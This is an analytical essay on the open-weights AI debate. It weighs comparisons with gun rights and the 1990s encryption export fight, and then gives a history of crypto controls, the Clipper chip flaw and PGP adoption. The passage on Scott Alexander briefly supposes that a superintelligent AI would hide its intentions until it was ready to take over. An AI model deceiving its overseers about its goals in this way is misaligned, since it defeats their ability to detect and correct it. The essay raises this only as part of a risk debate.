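Open Source Defense's *OSD 384* (2026), published after the government-ordered suspension of Anthropic's Fable model ended, makes the armed-citizenry case most bluntly. People who defend technology against regulation usually appeal to the First Amendment, the group says, because free speech is the only mainstream legal theory that obliges the government to leave them alone. It thinks the Second Amendment is "the better fit" as technology grows more dangerous, because calling a model speech tempts people to play down what it can do. Gun-rights advocates start by admitting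 the danger and argue that it is a reason to spread the technology widely, because the resulting good will deal with the bad.

Open Source Defense doesn't show that the good will deal with the bad. Its main evidence is the internet, which governments largely left alone and which the group says has brought consumers tens of trillions of dollars or more in benefits. The internet is a fair precedent for a disruptive technology, but a weaker one for a technology that might let a single user do great harm. The group's other example is nuclear power, which many people would say regulators had good reason to treat strictly.

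The group complains that Anthropic and OpenAI gave way to the government when they could have sued, and it calls the precedent potentially more destructive to freedom than any gun law. This is not a defense of open weights, because Anthropic could have sued and won and still been able to cut off its own customers. But the group also lists rights to create, sell, buy and possess AI, and a right to possess AI makes sense only for weights that a person can download, whereas nobody outside Anthropic possesses Fable. One of the newsletter's readers pointed out in a comment that models which run locally are much less exposed to official pressure than companies with huge bills to pay. The same reader thought that the crypto wars, the disputes over strong encryption, "were won by being impossible to stop", more than by any legal argument.

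Katherine Boyle works at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the first signers of the July letter on open weights. In *The Right to Bear Technology*, Boyle (2025) observes that the Second Amendment is the only one of the 27 amendments that gives Americans a right to a specific technology. She concludes from this that technology is a kind of force, the means by which Americans enforce the ideals in the First Amendment, and that the country owes its technical lead to a belief that everyone may use technology freely.

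Boyle's essay never discusses AI, though its title suggests support for open weights, and its history counts against the armed-citizenry comparison. Her examples are the firms and laboratories that armed the American state during the Cold War. In 1960 Lockheed, which built the Polaris missile, employed six times as many people in Sunnyvale as Hewlett-Packard did. The Defense Department bought 72% of all integrated circuits in 1965. She praises today's technology companies for returning to this work. The republicans who first argued for armed citizens did so because they feared a standing army, and they would not have expected anyone to treat that army's suppliers as successors to the militia.

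Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, gave a fuller argument without mentioning guns. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal for safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Howard reasoned that because anyone can put a general-purpose model to harmful use, a regulator who wants to guarantee safety must keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service. People with full access can study the weights, fine-tune them and use them to build better models, which increases their lead. He expected everyone who cares about power to seek the same access, by spending about $100 million on training or through bribery, blackmail and theft, while ordinary people are left with the restricted service. If AI becomes powerful enough, he argued, some of the groups with full access could become more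 powerful than any state, and large differences in power have in the past led to violence and the subjection of whole societies.

This is close to the gun owner's line about outlaws, and to Coin Center's complaint that restrictions bind only the people who obey them. Howard would rather trust the majority, who he thinks would use open models to spot threats and protect one another. He would regulate risky uses of AI instead of the models. He also objects to calling software sharing "proliferation", a word generally used for nuclear weapons, so he might not welcome the comparison with arms.

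His alarm is conditional, since he thought licensing would at worst be an unnecessary nuisance if AI turned out to be merely important. His claim that history shows violence is the only way to undo great differences in wealth and power is less convincing. The spread of education and the vote, which he holds up as the achievement of the Enlightenment, came in many countries through ordinary legislation. Washington did not adopt the licensing that worried him. Open models were clearly behind GPT-4 in July 2023, but they have stayed within about six months of the best closed models for several years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026).

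### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the most detailed recent version of this reasoning on 10 August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. His argument is about the balance of power and doesn't mention guns or the Second Amendment. He argues that people and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in a democracy, and that the safest thing to do with superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, is therefore to give it to everyone.

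He offers two thought experiments. A person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win cases she deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now, when one side often has more money and skill. Likewise, a person who alone had a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses, and every system would become more secure.

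The lawyer example is persuasive because a trial has two sides and a judge. When the lawyers are equally good, their skill cancels out and the merits of the case count for more. Hacking has no judge, and the attacker needs to succeed only once, so equal tools may not cancel out. For hacking, Zuckerberg relies on a prediction that superintelligence will make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

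Both examples also compare a world where one person has the technology with a world where everybody does. Most realistic options fall in between. Several closed companies could sell a superintelligent lawyer to anyone with a few dollars, and the courtroom would be just as fair. The thought experiments therefore support wide access, but the case for open weights needs a further reason, such as the fear that a company will withdraw or weaken the lawyer. A lawyer is also useless against a government that ignores its courts, as a tyranny does by definition.

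Zuckerberg warns that an imbalance of power between individuals and government could end in a totalitarian state, and he wants restrictions on personal AI only where they are truly required. He promises a private mode, modeled on WhatsApp's encryption, in which even Meta cannot see a user's information or give anyone else access to it. In the same passage he proposes that AI companies share unfinished versions of their newest models with the government, and provide engineers, so that it can secure critical systems before the public gets access to the models. He assumes that the police and the military have more weapons than citizens, and he expects defenders to have more compute as well. Madison was reassured that citizens would outnumber the army, whereas Zuckerberg takes comfort in the authorities being stronger than criminals and relies on privacy, competition and democratic institutions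 to restrain the authorities.

Most of what Zuckerberg describes would run on Meta's computers. His plan centres on personal agents for billions of people. Open models are a smaller part of it, though he promises that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". A critic in Tech Policy Press objected that he treats government as the only real threat to liberty and ignores the power of the few companies that control compute. Zuckerberg does say that nobody, himself included, should be the sole decision-maker, and he is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. Harrington would still have called Meta's users tenants, because Meta could end their access even if a private mode stopped it from reading their messages.

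Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies that older idea to open weights. He says only open weights let users truly own an AI, and that if AI becomes central to life, they could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He reports that supporters have adapted two slogans from the gun debate, one about only outlaws having AI and one about a good guy with an AI. Alexander is neutral. He wants to give open weights a chance, but he expects governments to ban them after someone first uses them in a serious attack. Private gun ownership in the United States has survived many serious attacks carried out with guns, but it has a constitutional amendment and a large, organised body of owners to defend it.

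## The case that both comparisons mislead

David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and a former national security journalist, used the slogan about a good guy with a gun as a warning in *Balance of terror*, an August 2026 reply to Zuckerberg that Open Forum republished. Other critics also doubt that comparisons with guns or encryption are a good guide to AI, though they disagree with Wroe, and with one another, about what to do instead.

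### Very big guns for everyone

Wroe accepts that people may value a right to armed self-defence for its own sake, but he rejects the argument that it reduces harm, which he thinks the figures on gun deaths refute. He compares releasing the most advanced models to everyone to giving "very big guns" to all 8.3 billion people on Earth and hoping that the good ones win.

Zuckerberg expects people with equal tools to keep one another in check. Wroe replies that Cold War strategists spent whole careers working out how two nuclear powers could coexist, and that billions of players would be far harder to stabilise. Even if a stable balance exists, the world might suffer terrible attacks before reaching it.

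Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also worries about timing. In *The Once And Future Fable #5* he argues that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first, because attackers with an equal model can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. Open release can give defenders an equal model at most. He adds that criminals used to be short of talent, since most skilled people don't want to be criminals, and that AI makes talent less necessary. This resembles the worry about Madison's ratio of citizens to soldiers, except that here criminals are the ones who no longer need many recruits.

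The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because a nuclear weapon protects its owner mainly by threatening retaliation, while a model can repair the software that another model might attack. Wroe makes a better point about Zuckerberg's balance of power, which exempts biological threats. Wroe doubts that a strategy that needs an exception for the most dangerous use is reliable for hacking. It might still be, because a software company can often ship a repair in days, while nobody can vaccinate a country that fast.

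Wroe also accuses the advocates of offering a false choice between releasing everything and concentrating power in a government and one or two companies. He says nobody proposes unlimited access for governments and none for everyone else, and that the real alternative is "responsible, judicious regulation by accountable and elected governments".

He is probably right about what people propose in public. But Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its models, and Zuckerberg wants other companies to do something similar. A head start of a few months is much less than a monopoly, but it is the kind of advantage Howard warned about. Wroe's alternative therefore depends on the regulator staying accountable, and he doesn't discuss what citizens should do if it stops being accountable.

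### What open weights leave closed

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, think the word "open" causes much of the confusion. They divide an AI system into eight components:

- compute, including the electricity to run it
- training data
- source code
- weights
- system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's question
- operational controls and records, such as content filters and logs
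- the applications through which people use the model
- the people who build it, from researchers to the low-paid workers who rate its answers.

Each can be more or less open, and opening one may help with safety or competition while opening another does harm.

Open-source software was simpler because nearly all its value lay in the source code, from which anyone could rebuild the program. *Open-Access AI* (2024), an earlier article by the same three writers, gives the example of Apple, which built the core of its Mac and iPhone operating systems from other people's open code. Nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3 in that way, because Meta published the weights but not the training data. The writers compare the task to working out a recipe from a finished cake.

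A rich enough company can avoid depending on a model's original developer. By the trio's own account, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built on open Western designs and produced models that rival the best closed ones. But someone who can only fine-tune a model still depends on its original developer for the next big improvement, unlike a Linux user.

Nobel and colleagues criticize the comparison with software, but their criticism also applies to the comparison with encryption. PGP ran on an ordinary computer, whereas a large open model usually needs rented servers, so its user is closer to a gun owner who has to keep buying ammunition.

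On this view, open weights pose two dangers to democracy. One is that they create a "facade of democratic control" while a few companies still own the cloud servers and popular applications, and so decide what most people can do with AI. The other is that no one can control weights once they are published, so society can't enforce its rules or find anyone to hold responsible, even though each user has gained power.

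The complaints that cloud companies control open models and that nobody can control them can both be true, but of different users. A business with a million customers needs a cloud provider, while a fraudster or a dissident can run a model on one good machine. Any rule that restricts the fraudster is therefore likely to restrict the dissident too.

Nobel and colleagues, who are not hostile to openness, worry that treating it as all or nothing makes a complete ban thinkable. Governments targeted particular kinds of open code, including strong encryption and tools for unlocking DVDs, but never came close to outlawing open-source software itself. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most advanced models to maintain safeguards after release, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

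### Anthropic's conditions

Dario Amodei's July statement for Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear, which Coin Center and the Human Rights Foundation would recognise, is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to dominate other countries and repress its own people. He thinks open weights are almost irrelevant to this, because the worst model might be one that China trains in secret for its army and security ministry. To prevent it, he wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation, and his plan does not involve citizens having their own copies of a model.

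His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave dangerously on their own. He does think open weights carry more risk here, since a developer can't monitor or withdraw them. But he says that forbidding American businesses to use them wouldn't stop criminals and would only protect American AI companies from competition. He instead wants mandatory testing of capable models in every country, including China.

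Amodei also doubts the industry letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while defending a population would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid vaccines. He wants testing before release to settle such questions. A test can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but it will provide little evidence of how fast a country can make and distribute a vaccine.

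In Techdirt, Mike Masnick replied that Anthropic opposes a ban on open models while asking the government to ban whatever makes them good. He argues that if testing catches dangerous capabilities regardless of their source, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper rivals. He also expects compulsory testing to become box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford.

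In his point about distillation, Masnick leaves out Amodei's reason for the measure, which is to slow a rival state. The effect on open models could still be much as Masnick describes, because Chinese companies publish most of the best ones and, according to Amodei, distillation helps keep China within a few months of the lead. On testing, Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. These exemptions would address part of the complaint about cost.

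An open model that fails the test poses a harder problem. The developer of a closed model can add filters, vet its customers and release it anyway, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. A developer that publishes weights can't rely on filters, because users can remove them. Two equally capable models could therefore get the same test result, and only the closed one would reach the public. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Anthropic's statement leaves readers to draw the obvious conclusion. Amodei mentions research on training models in modules, which might make open ones safer. If it doesn't, Masnick's description will be roughly accurate for the most capable models, although banning them could still be justified if the danger is real.

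Anthropic objected to the June order on the grounds that other models already offered the same capability. That objection is also in tension with its position in July. The Next Web points out that defenders of open weights make the same argument against restricting them. Anthropic could fairly answer that the argument applies only to capabilities that are already common.

### Waiting for the first attack

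Alexander accepts more of the advocates' case than the other doubters do, granting that open weights may keep people from becoming "corporate serfs". He still doubts openness will last. But he thinks people worried about AI would be foolish to put their effort into a ban now, because the coalition for open weights is strong and would defeat them.

He reasons that the public hates to prepare for a disaster and then reacts, or overreacts, once one has begun. Campaigners should therefore push for action in advance only where the first warning would come too late. He says a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't include hacking, because he expects that criminals will do some billions of dollars of damage with an open model, and that governments will then panic and ban open weights.

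For biological attacks, he cites Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks, in which the median number of deaths is zero. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack should be small enough to serve as a warning. He concedes that there may be no small attack before a large one, because biological attacks are rare and AI is improving fast.

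Another difficulty, which Alexander doesn't discuss, is that a ban after the first attack would stop new releases, but the model the attacker used would still be on thousands of disks. For the reason Amodei gives, this matters more for disease than for hacking, where defenders can repair the software under attack.

Alexander may not be much of an ally to advocates of open weights, because he predicts that their freedom will last only until someone abuses it badly enough. He says there are other ways to remain free yeomen but that they are "fewer and harder", and he doesn't list them. Wroe and others would list elected government first.

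### Institutions first

These doubters agree, to different degrees, that courts, elections, a free press and divided government restrain rulers, and that tools matter only through those institutions. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that the United States has survived for 250 years because of checks and balances, since its presidents were not all saints or geniuses. It adds that no model, however good its character, can replace the democratic process.

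The best argument for this view is that a tool's effect on freedom depends on who uses it and on the institutions around them. An encrypted app can keep a reporter's source safe, but a corrupt minister has little to fear unless a newspaper can print the story and voters or prosecutors can act on it. A model on a laptop can draft an excellent lawsuit, but the lawsuit is useless if the judge isn't independent. A rifle works equally well for a citizen defending an elected assembly and for a member of a party militia storming it. If that is right, knowing that a tool has spread isn't enough to predict much about whether people will be free. Madison partly agreed, since he relied on elected state governments as well as on arms.

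Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, gives a smaller, current example in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg promises to empower individuals and offers the company's $50 billion data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, as a model for dealing with local communities. Newton cites New York Times reporting that the deal involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements and up to $10 billion in tax breaks, and that officials held no public meeting before unveiling it. Residents could have had no say in the deal even if each had a superintelligent assistant.

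Defenders of open weights reply that a tyrant captures these institutions first. He fills the courts with loyal judges, has friends buy the newspapers and rewrites the election rules, often through steps that look legal. By the time citizens most need protection, he controls the institutions meant to provide it. Gladstein works with activists whose governments already control the courts, so advice to rely on the courts is no use to them.

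Capture can also happen quietly in a democracy. Scott (2026) warns on the site ScheerPost that government-backed oversight of the most advanced AI could make the few companies that build it indispensable to writing the rules meant to restrain them. In *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Masnick, who otherwise distrusts Zuckerberg, agrees with him that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has historically gone badly.

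This reply shows that institutions can fail, but not that downloaded models could do their job. Plans to spread AI widely may also need working institutions. Gamma Interface (2026), a site that favours distributing AI before power over it becomes concentrated, acknowledges this. It says that democratic governments may centralise AI to keep up with autocracies, and that a plan that needs strong democratic institutions rests on a foundation that is "visibly eroding".

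*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, takes a position in between. It holds that powerful AI can't be open, anonymous and safe for everyone at once. It argues that unverified strangers should not get help making a pathogen, but also that a democracy that centralises AI to beat China is competing at something an authoritarian state does better. It therefore wants citizens to choose the trade-offs openly.

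Much of the disagreement concerns countries where a ruler has taken some courts and newspapers but not all of them. Private tools might keep the rest working there, or they might help the ruler and his supporters more. Evidence on six questions would help to decide how far the two precedents apply:

- Did governments fail to stop strong encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy it, or because judges, companies and legislators opposed them?
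- Has widespread encryption reduced surveillance, or have states found other ways to watch people?
- Have armed citizens prevented or ended tyranny, and would they have done so without organisation and allies?
- Can people make, run and keep capable models without permission from a government, a chipmaker or a cloud company?
- Do open weights help citizens more than they help states and criminals?
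- Would American courts treat published weights as speech, a question Rozenshtein has examined in Lawfare, or as something closer to a weapon?

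## Why governments failed to stop strong encryption in the 1990s

The American government lost the dispute over strong encryption slowly and not completely. Officials failed to control research in the 1970s, then controlled products with considerable success. The claim that control is futile rests on the assumption that the government lost because anyone could copy the code, but officials did not give up most of their control over products until January 2000, more than eight years after PGP had reached the internet.

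### From research to products

For decades after the Second World War, cryptography was almost entirely a military technology. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published "New Directions in Cryptography". Van Oorschot recounts in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* that the paper explained public-key encryption and what became known as Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two people agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. Three researchers at MIT followed with RSA, which they published in full in 1978.

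Officials tried to discourage this work. An employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, unofficially warned a professional engineering society that a talk by Hellman's group might break export law. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the group consulted Stanford's lawyers and the talk went ahead. The NSA also hoped a committee on the subject would recommend legal limits on publication. According to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005), the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers for comment.

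The government had more power over companies. No American law stopped people from using encryption within the country, but the export rules classed it as a munition. A company that wanted to sell it abroad needed a State Department licence naming the customer, and getting one could take months. Officials could refuse even if the customer would then buy the same thing elsewhere.

These rules also weakened the encryption that Americans used. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could build a stronger version for the home market, but the second version cost money and had to work with the first, and foreign customers would notice that theirs was weaker. Diffie and Landau say domestic demand for security wasn't strong enough to justify the trouble.

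In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with the software company RSA Data Security to speed up approval for products with keys of no more than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. A 56-bit key would have taken 65,000 times as long.

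### PGP on disk and on paper

Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP in 1991, while the Senate was considering a non-binding resolution that makers of communications systems should ensure the government could read messages sent over them. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for a later court case, he says he gave the program away to "inoculate the body politic" before strong encryption became illegal. The Independent reported that a friend sent it to computer bulletin boards, and it soon spread abroad, although its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed.

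Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charges or an explanation. In *News Release*, his lawyer Dubois (1996) guessed that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government feared a court would strike the law down. He also warned that exporting cryptographic software was still illegal. The decision is therefore poor evidence that officials thought control was hopeless. The investigation may even have helped PGP. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) thought that press coverage and the program's "forbidden" flavour had made it more popular.

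The preface was for a 1995 MIT Press book containing PGP's entire source code. Zimmermann reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. The State Department had already cleared another book of cryptographic code for export, but when a programmer named Karn asked to export essentially the same code on a floppy disk, officials classed the disk as a defence article. MIT Press had asked for a ruling on the PGP book but had received no answer when Zimmermann made his statement.

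The publisher had set the code in a typeface that a scanner could read. By September 1995, someone at the University of Bremen was working from a copy and asking whether German law allowed him to post the result, according to *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (1995). In 1997 activists also scanned the printed code of PGP 5.0, which filled 12 volumes and about 6,000 pages. They took the books to Norway (The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*), and more than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours turning them back into a program (Financial Cryptography, 2008).

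People abroad had been using electronic versions of PGP since 1991, but the books gave them a legal copy. Model weights would be much harder to export in print. At four characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page, printing Beam's weights would take nearly 670 million pages.

### How the Clipper chip would have worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993. Officials persuaded AT&T to use the chip and agreed to buy many of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model.

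Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains how police would have listened to a call:

1. The two devices agreed on an 80-bit key for the call.
2. The chip sent a 128-bit block of data along with the call. The block held the chip's serial number, a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors, and a copy of the call's key, which the chip had encrypted with another key unique to itself. The chip then encrypted the whole block with a key that all such devices shared.
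3. Agents tapping the line recorded the block and the call. They had the shared key, so they could open the block and read the serial number.
4. They gave that number to two escrow agencies. Each agency held one part of the chip's unique key, and agents needed both parts.
5. With the unique key, the agents could recover the call's key and decrypt the conversation.

To stop people from leaving out the block, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid one. But it didn't have the other chip's unique key, so it couldn't check whether the copy of the call's key was genuine. It could only test the checksum, and a 16-bit checksum has just 65,536 possible values.

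Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found this weakness in 1994 by experimenting on a related device that the NSA had given him. He could try invented blocks until the chip accepted one, which took about 65,536 attempts. Another user's chip would accept that block too, but agents who opened it would find nothing useful. A criminal could therefore have used the NSA's strong cipher without giving the government access to the messages.

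The federal standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that the technology still met its basic aim of giving users security while preserving lawful wiretaps. It added that private use was voluntary and that most people's calls had little protection. That was fair, but a voluntary scheme needed willing customers, and AT&T was the only company that ever produced a full Clipper product.

Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw. Clipper required a special chip at a time when ordinary software could encrypt messages for almost nothing, and a database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves. Clipper's failure shows that customers didn't want escrow, but the government never required Americans to use it, so the failure doesn't show that the government couldn't have imposed it.

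### Why spare keys are dangerous

Officials kept seeking access to encrypted data under the name "key recovery". In 1997 eleven specialists, including Abelson, Anderson, Diffie and Blaze, set out the technical objections in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They examined what the government wanted from any design, rather than one particular design. It wanted access to both live communications and stored files within two hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge.

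A company may want a spare key to its own archive in case an employee loses the original. It doesn't need one for a phone call, because if the key fails, the callers can hang up and agree on a new one. Good systems destroy each call's key when the call ends, so that a later theft can't expose what was said. Key recovery would require someone to keep the means of decrypting the call.

Those stored keys would be a valuable target for thieves, spies and corrupt insiders. The staff guarding them would also have to check requests from foreign agencies and more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies, with little time to spot a forgery. Abelson and colleagues warned that such a system might be too insecure and too expensive, perhaps costing many billions of dollars, though they did not call it impossible.

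This is a strong argument against key recovery, and it would apply to any plan to give officials a secret way into private AI conversations. It applies much less to a rule against publishing weights, because keeping a model's weights private doesn't make the model less secure, while adding a second key makes encryption less secure for the person using it.

### The rules loosen

In the summer of 1996, a National Academies panel concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and recommended looser export controls. Thirteen of its sixteen members had received security clearances, and many opponents of the controls had expected the panel to side with the government.

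That November, President Clinton moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. The White House (1996) cited encryption's growing civilian use and its market's importance to the American economy. But the administration still wanted key recovery. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing or selling products with key recovery, and they had to renew the permission every six months. The rule exempted source code printed in a book, but not the same code on a disk.

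The government dropped the condition for 56-bit products in September 1998, before the two years were up. By then customers wanted 128-bit encryption, and stronger encryption seemed to cost no more to build or run. In December American negotiators persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to limit the exemption for mass-market encryption to keys of 64 bits or fewer, but each country could still apply the agreement as it chose. After revelations about Echelon, an American-led interception network, many Europeans suspected the United States of commercial spying and became less willing to cooperate.

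Vice President Al Gore announced a broader retreat in September 1999. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect the following January and let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers in nearly every country. People who posted open-source encryption code only had to notify the bureau. The government still reviewed products before sale, required reports afterwards and could refuse sales to foreign governments and armies, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Diffie and Landau call the change a virtually complete capitulation, but also "a clever compromise", because the government kept tighter control over products for protecting large national networks, the main target of American eavesdropping.

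### What changed the government's mind

The ease of copying encryption software does not by itself explain why the controls failed. They lasted until 2000, and the administration renewed them in 1996, when PGP was already in use around the world. The biggest change between 1991 and 2000 was that people began to do business on the internet, which required encryption because few people would type a credit card number into a website if anyone along the way could read it.

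In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Meredith Whittaker (2024), president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, points out that companies rapidly adopted SSL, which protected online payments, while large email providers never made PGP part of their standard service. Programmers could copy either one, but businesses needed SSL, but not PGP, to make money. The comparison is imperfect because PGP was also harder to use, but it suggests that commercial demand did more than copying to bring encryption to ordinary people.

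Foreign suppliers gave American companies a good argument against the controls. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeats that count. Some American companies competed from abroad. Sameer Parekh recalls in *Own a piece of the crypto wars* that his company, C2Net, hired an offshore team to write its software beyond the reach of the controls.

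Foreign competition didn't by itself persuade the government to loosen export controls. Clinton (1996) declared in his order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, that exports could harm national security even when buyers could get comparable products elsewhere. Officials responded faster when American companies were about to lose sales. In June 2000 the European Union freed encryption exports among its members and close partners, and the Clinton administration adopted similar rules the next month.

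Congress also pressed the administration to loosen its controls on encryption. In 1997 the FBI's director lobbied a House committee for an amendment that would have put a government trapdoor in encryption products, according to Blue Owl Group's *From PGP To ChatGPT*, but the committee rejected it. By 1999 a bill to relax the export rules had cleared five committees, and Vice President Al Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. By relaxing the rules itself, the administration avoided a law that would have taken the decision away from it. Officials also had reason to worry about the courts, where Daniel Bernstein's free-speech challenge to the controls had won twice.

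Civil liberties groups helped defeat Clipper and kept the issue in the news. But they had been making much the same case since 1993, and the government gave way only when large companies had a lot to lose. The armed forces were also changing their minds, because they wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which needed to be secure.

Commercial pressure therefore probably determined when the government retreated and how far. Copying still mattered because it made the companies' complaint hard to answer. Officials were asking them to give up sales to withhold something that foreigners could download for free. If strong encryption had existed only inside a few American firms, the companies might have had to wait much longer for the government to retreat.

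Some veterans of the dispute doubt that the government was defeated. In *The PGPi scanning project*, Muffett quotes Ian Grigg calling the government's move "a tactical withdrawal from ground that wasn't sustainable". Whittaker suspects that the security agencies gave way partly because they expected to get data from internet companies instead, though she admits she has no hard proof.

### What the controls achieved

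Diffie and Landau judge that export controls held back the spread of cryptography for forty of the controls' fifty years. When they first wrote, in 2000, encryption protected only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications. They had some reason to stress the damage, since they opposed the controls and worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser ones. But Parekh remembers the period similarly, and says most American companies chose to sell "broken products" to foreign customers.

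Government controls were only one reason encryption spread slowly. Patents on public-key methods were also a major barrier for most people and companies that wanted to use them, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly. The Diffie-Hellman patent didn't expire until 1997. Diffie and Landau write that encryption was also difficult to build into communications systems and was of little use until most other people had it.

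Better evidence that programmers complied with the export rules came in 2015, when researchers disclosed two attacks called FREAK and Logjam. To satisfy the rules, programmers in the 1990s had given web software a deliberately weak mode, with public keys of 512 bits, or about 155 digits. Many websites still supported that mode fifteen years after the rules changed. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could make them use it and then break the weak key. FREAK worked against RSA and Logjam against Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Americans visiting American websites were also vulnerable, although the export rules had never applied to them.

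These attacks show that companies obeyed the controls so widely that the weakness became part of the web's basic software, though they don't prove that the controls helped the NSA catch anyone. The government couldn't keep PGP from a determined foreigner, but it could still decide what encryption millions of people got by default.

The first premise of the argument from encryption is therefore only partly right. Governments couldn't recall PGP, but they can restrict a technology without recalling it. A rule that made American cloud companies liable for hosting Chinese models, like the one officials discussed in 2026, might keep those models out of most hospitals and banks even if it did little to stop a criminal with his own machine. How long the rule lasted might depend on how badly businesses wanted the models. Demand already seems considerable, judging by the companies that signed the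 July letter on open weights.

A regulator may also want only a delay. If a dangerous capability reaches the public five years later, defenders have five more years to prepare, even if control eventually fails. The United States did not try its strongest option in the 1990s, a ban on possessing strong encryption. GILC's global survey *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* found strong domestic controls on using cryptography in only a small number of countries, mostly ones with little respect for human rights. Americans could legally run PGP at home throughout the dispute, so their experience can't show how well such a ban would have worked.

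## Whether widespread encryption has restrained surveillance

By 2000 American companies could sell strong encryption to almost anyone, but for more than a decade few people used it for personal messages. That changed between 2013 and 2016, when a handful of companies turned encryption on for their customers. Governments now find it much harder to collect the content of messages in bulk. Encryption has done far less to hide who is talking to whom, or to protect someone whose phone the police can seize or hack.

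### Why so few people used PGP

PGP has been free since 1991. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022) measured how often people at a large university encrypted email with PGP or with S/MIME, a rival standard. The data covered 37,089 users and 81.6 million messages over 27 years. Users encrypted 0.06% of the messages, and only 5.46% of users ever tried either method. Even people who had exchanged S/MIME keys encrypted 3.36% of their emails to one another.

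A 1999 laboratory test, "Why Johnny Can't Encrypt", helps to explain this. The researchers asked twelve experienced email users to imagine they were coordinating a political campaign. Each had 90 minutes to send the candidate's secret itinerary in a signed and encrypted email to five colleagues, played by the researchers. To do this, a participant had to create a pair of keys, publish the public one, collect the colleagues' public keys and encrypt the message with those.

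Four of the twelve managed it. Seven at first encrypted with only their own public keys, as if Ana had locked her message to Ben with her own key, so that only she could open it. Three sent the itinerary unencrypted. Two noticed immediately, but the third seemed to think the program had encrypted it for him.

In a 2015 follow-up, other researchers gave pairs of people a newer PGP program called Mailvelope. BuzzFeed News reported that nine pairs failed, and that only one of the nine got as far as exchanging public keys. *SoK* (2018), a review of research on email security, lists Zimmermann himself among the experts abandoning PGP and quotes Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the Signal app, calling it a "glorious experiment that has run its course".

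People with a stronger reason to encrypt did better. For *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)* (2021), Borradaile, Kretschmer and colleagues surveyed 19 people, nearly all from American activist groups, who had attended a PGP workshop. Between 6 and 40 months after the workshop, more than half were still using PGP. Over 100 people had followed the workshops' 20-step worksheet, and all but one had sent an encrypted email by the end, so a trainer could help people past most of the problems that had stopped the 1999 participants.

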